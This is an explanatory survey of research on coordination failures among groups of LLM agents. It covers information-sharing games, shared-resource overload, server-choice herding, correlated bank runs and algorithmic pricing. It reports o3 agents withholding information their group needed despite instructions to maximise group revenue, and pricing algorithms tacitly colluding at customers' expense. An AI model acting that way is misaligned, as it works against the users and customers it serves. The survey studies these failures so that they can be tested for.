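*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) added a round of messages to a four-player stag hunt and found that it increased cooperation, as in the experiments on people. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) had language models play a minimum-effort game, in which each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. The paper uses this and five other games to predict how well teams of models will do scientific work, so developers may be able to use such games, which are cheap to run, to anticipate expensive failures.

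### Do stronger models do better?

Capability and cooperation have shown no steady relationship so far. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested models that had no reason not to cooperate. Ten copies of a model each held different information that others needed for their tasks, sharing it carried no penalty, and the prompt told all of them to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated either the requests for information or the replies, to see which the models were getting wrong. The scores are percentages of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

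| Model | Agents do everything | Agents only reply and submit | Agents only ask and submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Groups of o3 agents did far worse than groups of the weaker o3-mini, and general ability did not predict group scores across the eight models tested. The o3 groups could do the task almost perfectly when software answered every request, but on their own the agents withheld information. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. Models that struggled with the procedure did about twice as well when the prompt spelled out the steps. All eight models are from 2025, and the newest models may behave differently.

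Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, claim that more capable agents make failure more common. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 per cent, whereas agents choosing at random at a suitable rate would do so 26 to 31 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about capability, because other conditions differed between the runs. The payoffs also gave agents little reason to prevent an overload, because when there was one user too many, an agent that stayed away would end the overload but still get the same penalty.

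At the slowest refilling speed in the energy experiment, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent but made no significant difference to GPT's or Grok's. Better reasoning can correct short-sightedness, but the extra 15 minutes in Braess's road network would remain because the drivers there already make no mistakes.

### Passing alone and failing together

A group can fail even when every agent draws the right conclusion from correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to send to server A or server B before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. By the last round, nine jobs remained, of which A could process six and B two. The researchers told the agents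 that A would keep working once it recovered, and showed them a record of a job that A had just completed. In all 24 groups running Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents then chose A, so each group completed six jobs and left B idle.

A test of any one of these agents would count its choice of A as a success, because the agent recognised that A was working again. But with everyone at A, each job had only a two in three chance of getting through. An agent that switched to B alone would certainly have had its job accepted, so this was not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, seven agents choose A and two choose B, and eight jobs get done. There are 36 ways to pick the two, and an agent has no information about whether it is one of them. If each agent had independently chosen B with probability two ninths, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

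All five models in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, left capacity unused. The researchers then gave every agent a number without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests and completed more jobs than when the numbers were the same, but overall the models still chose each server about as often as before. Knowing how often one agent chooses server A is therefore not enough to predict the group's result, which also depends on whether the agents choose it at the same time.

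Some group failures are easier to foresee from tests of one agent if the tester varies what the other agents do. An agent that cooperates only when most others do may pass a test with cooperative partners, but a group of its copies could still settle on defection. Willis and colleagues check for this by running each program against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players in a short four-player game. The result is much like the reaction curve in Cooper and John's model, and a tester can use it to look for bad equilibria.

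They also test groups with different shares of selfish and public-spirited strategies. Gemini's strategies for harvesting a shared resource did well in groups of four whatever the mix, but in groups of 64 they reached only half the best possible score even when all were public-spirited. A developer that tested only small groups would have missed this. In their energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare each group with a planner facing the same conditions, which shows whether a better result was possible. Carichon and colleagues call for more benchmarks and simulations of this kind. Most existing tests use copies of one model, but different users will often choose different models.

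### Agents that manage money

If similar AI agents manage many people's savings, they could make bank runs more likely as well as faster. In Diamond's bank, 25 of the 100 depositors need their money early, and the other 75 should wait unless they expect more than 56 withdrawals in total. Suppose each of the 75 has an AI agent with a 10 per cent chance of believing a false rumour and withdrawing. If the agents err independently, about seven or eight will withdraw, the bank will pay them, and everyone who waits will get about $1.73 instead of $1.81. If all 75 agents are copies that read the same news in the same way, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all withdraw and the bank fails. Testing one agent would show the same error rate in both cases.

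The copies also have a 90 per cent chance of all ignoring the rumour, so their similarity makes small losses rarer and large ones more common. The agents' speed makes large losses harder to stop, because the bank has no time to deny the rumour.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that independent mistakes by AI shopping agents about what their users want largely cancel out across a big market, but that prices may stop reflecting what people want if the agents share a bias. More variety among agents does not always help, however. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that using several different models made overload more likely when a shared resource was scarce and less likely when it was abundant.

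Evidence from finance concerns trading more than bank deposits. The economists Hadfield and Koh describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which algorithms learn to trade an asset of uncertain value. An algorithm that has bad luck after an aggressive trade can learn to stop trading aggressively. All of the algorithms may end up trading cautiously, which amounts to collusion even though they never communicated. Separate learning systems can thus fall into the same pattern, but mutual caution among traders is almost the opposite of a panic. The idea that AI agents will make bank runs more likely is plausible, but so far it rests mainly on theory and on how human depositors behaved at Silicon Valley Bank.

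### How much of this has really happened?

Most of these failures have occurred only in simulations. Many of the experiments used small, cheap models and did not let the agents communicate, although real agents often could. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not predictions. Operators can also change the rules when something goes wrong. For example, a restaurant can charge for unused tables.

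Some documented cases come from outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' crawlers, which download web pages as training data. These programs sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline. This resembles an overused commons, since the crawlers can't use a site that is down either. But the companies can crawl other sites, while the site's owners and visitors suffer most of the harm. The flash crash of 2010 is another case, though it involved trading programs much simpler than today's AI agents.

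Algorithmic pricing is a clearer case of lasting harm. Besides the simulations in which algorithms learn to keep prices high, Hadfield and Koh point to real-world evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. Sellers who gain at their customers' expense have, by their own measure, solved a cooperation problem, so this is not a coordination failure. A group-level test that added up only the agents' payoffs would score them highly, so a test for this kind of harm has to count the customers' payoffs too.
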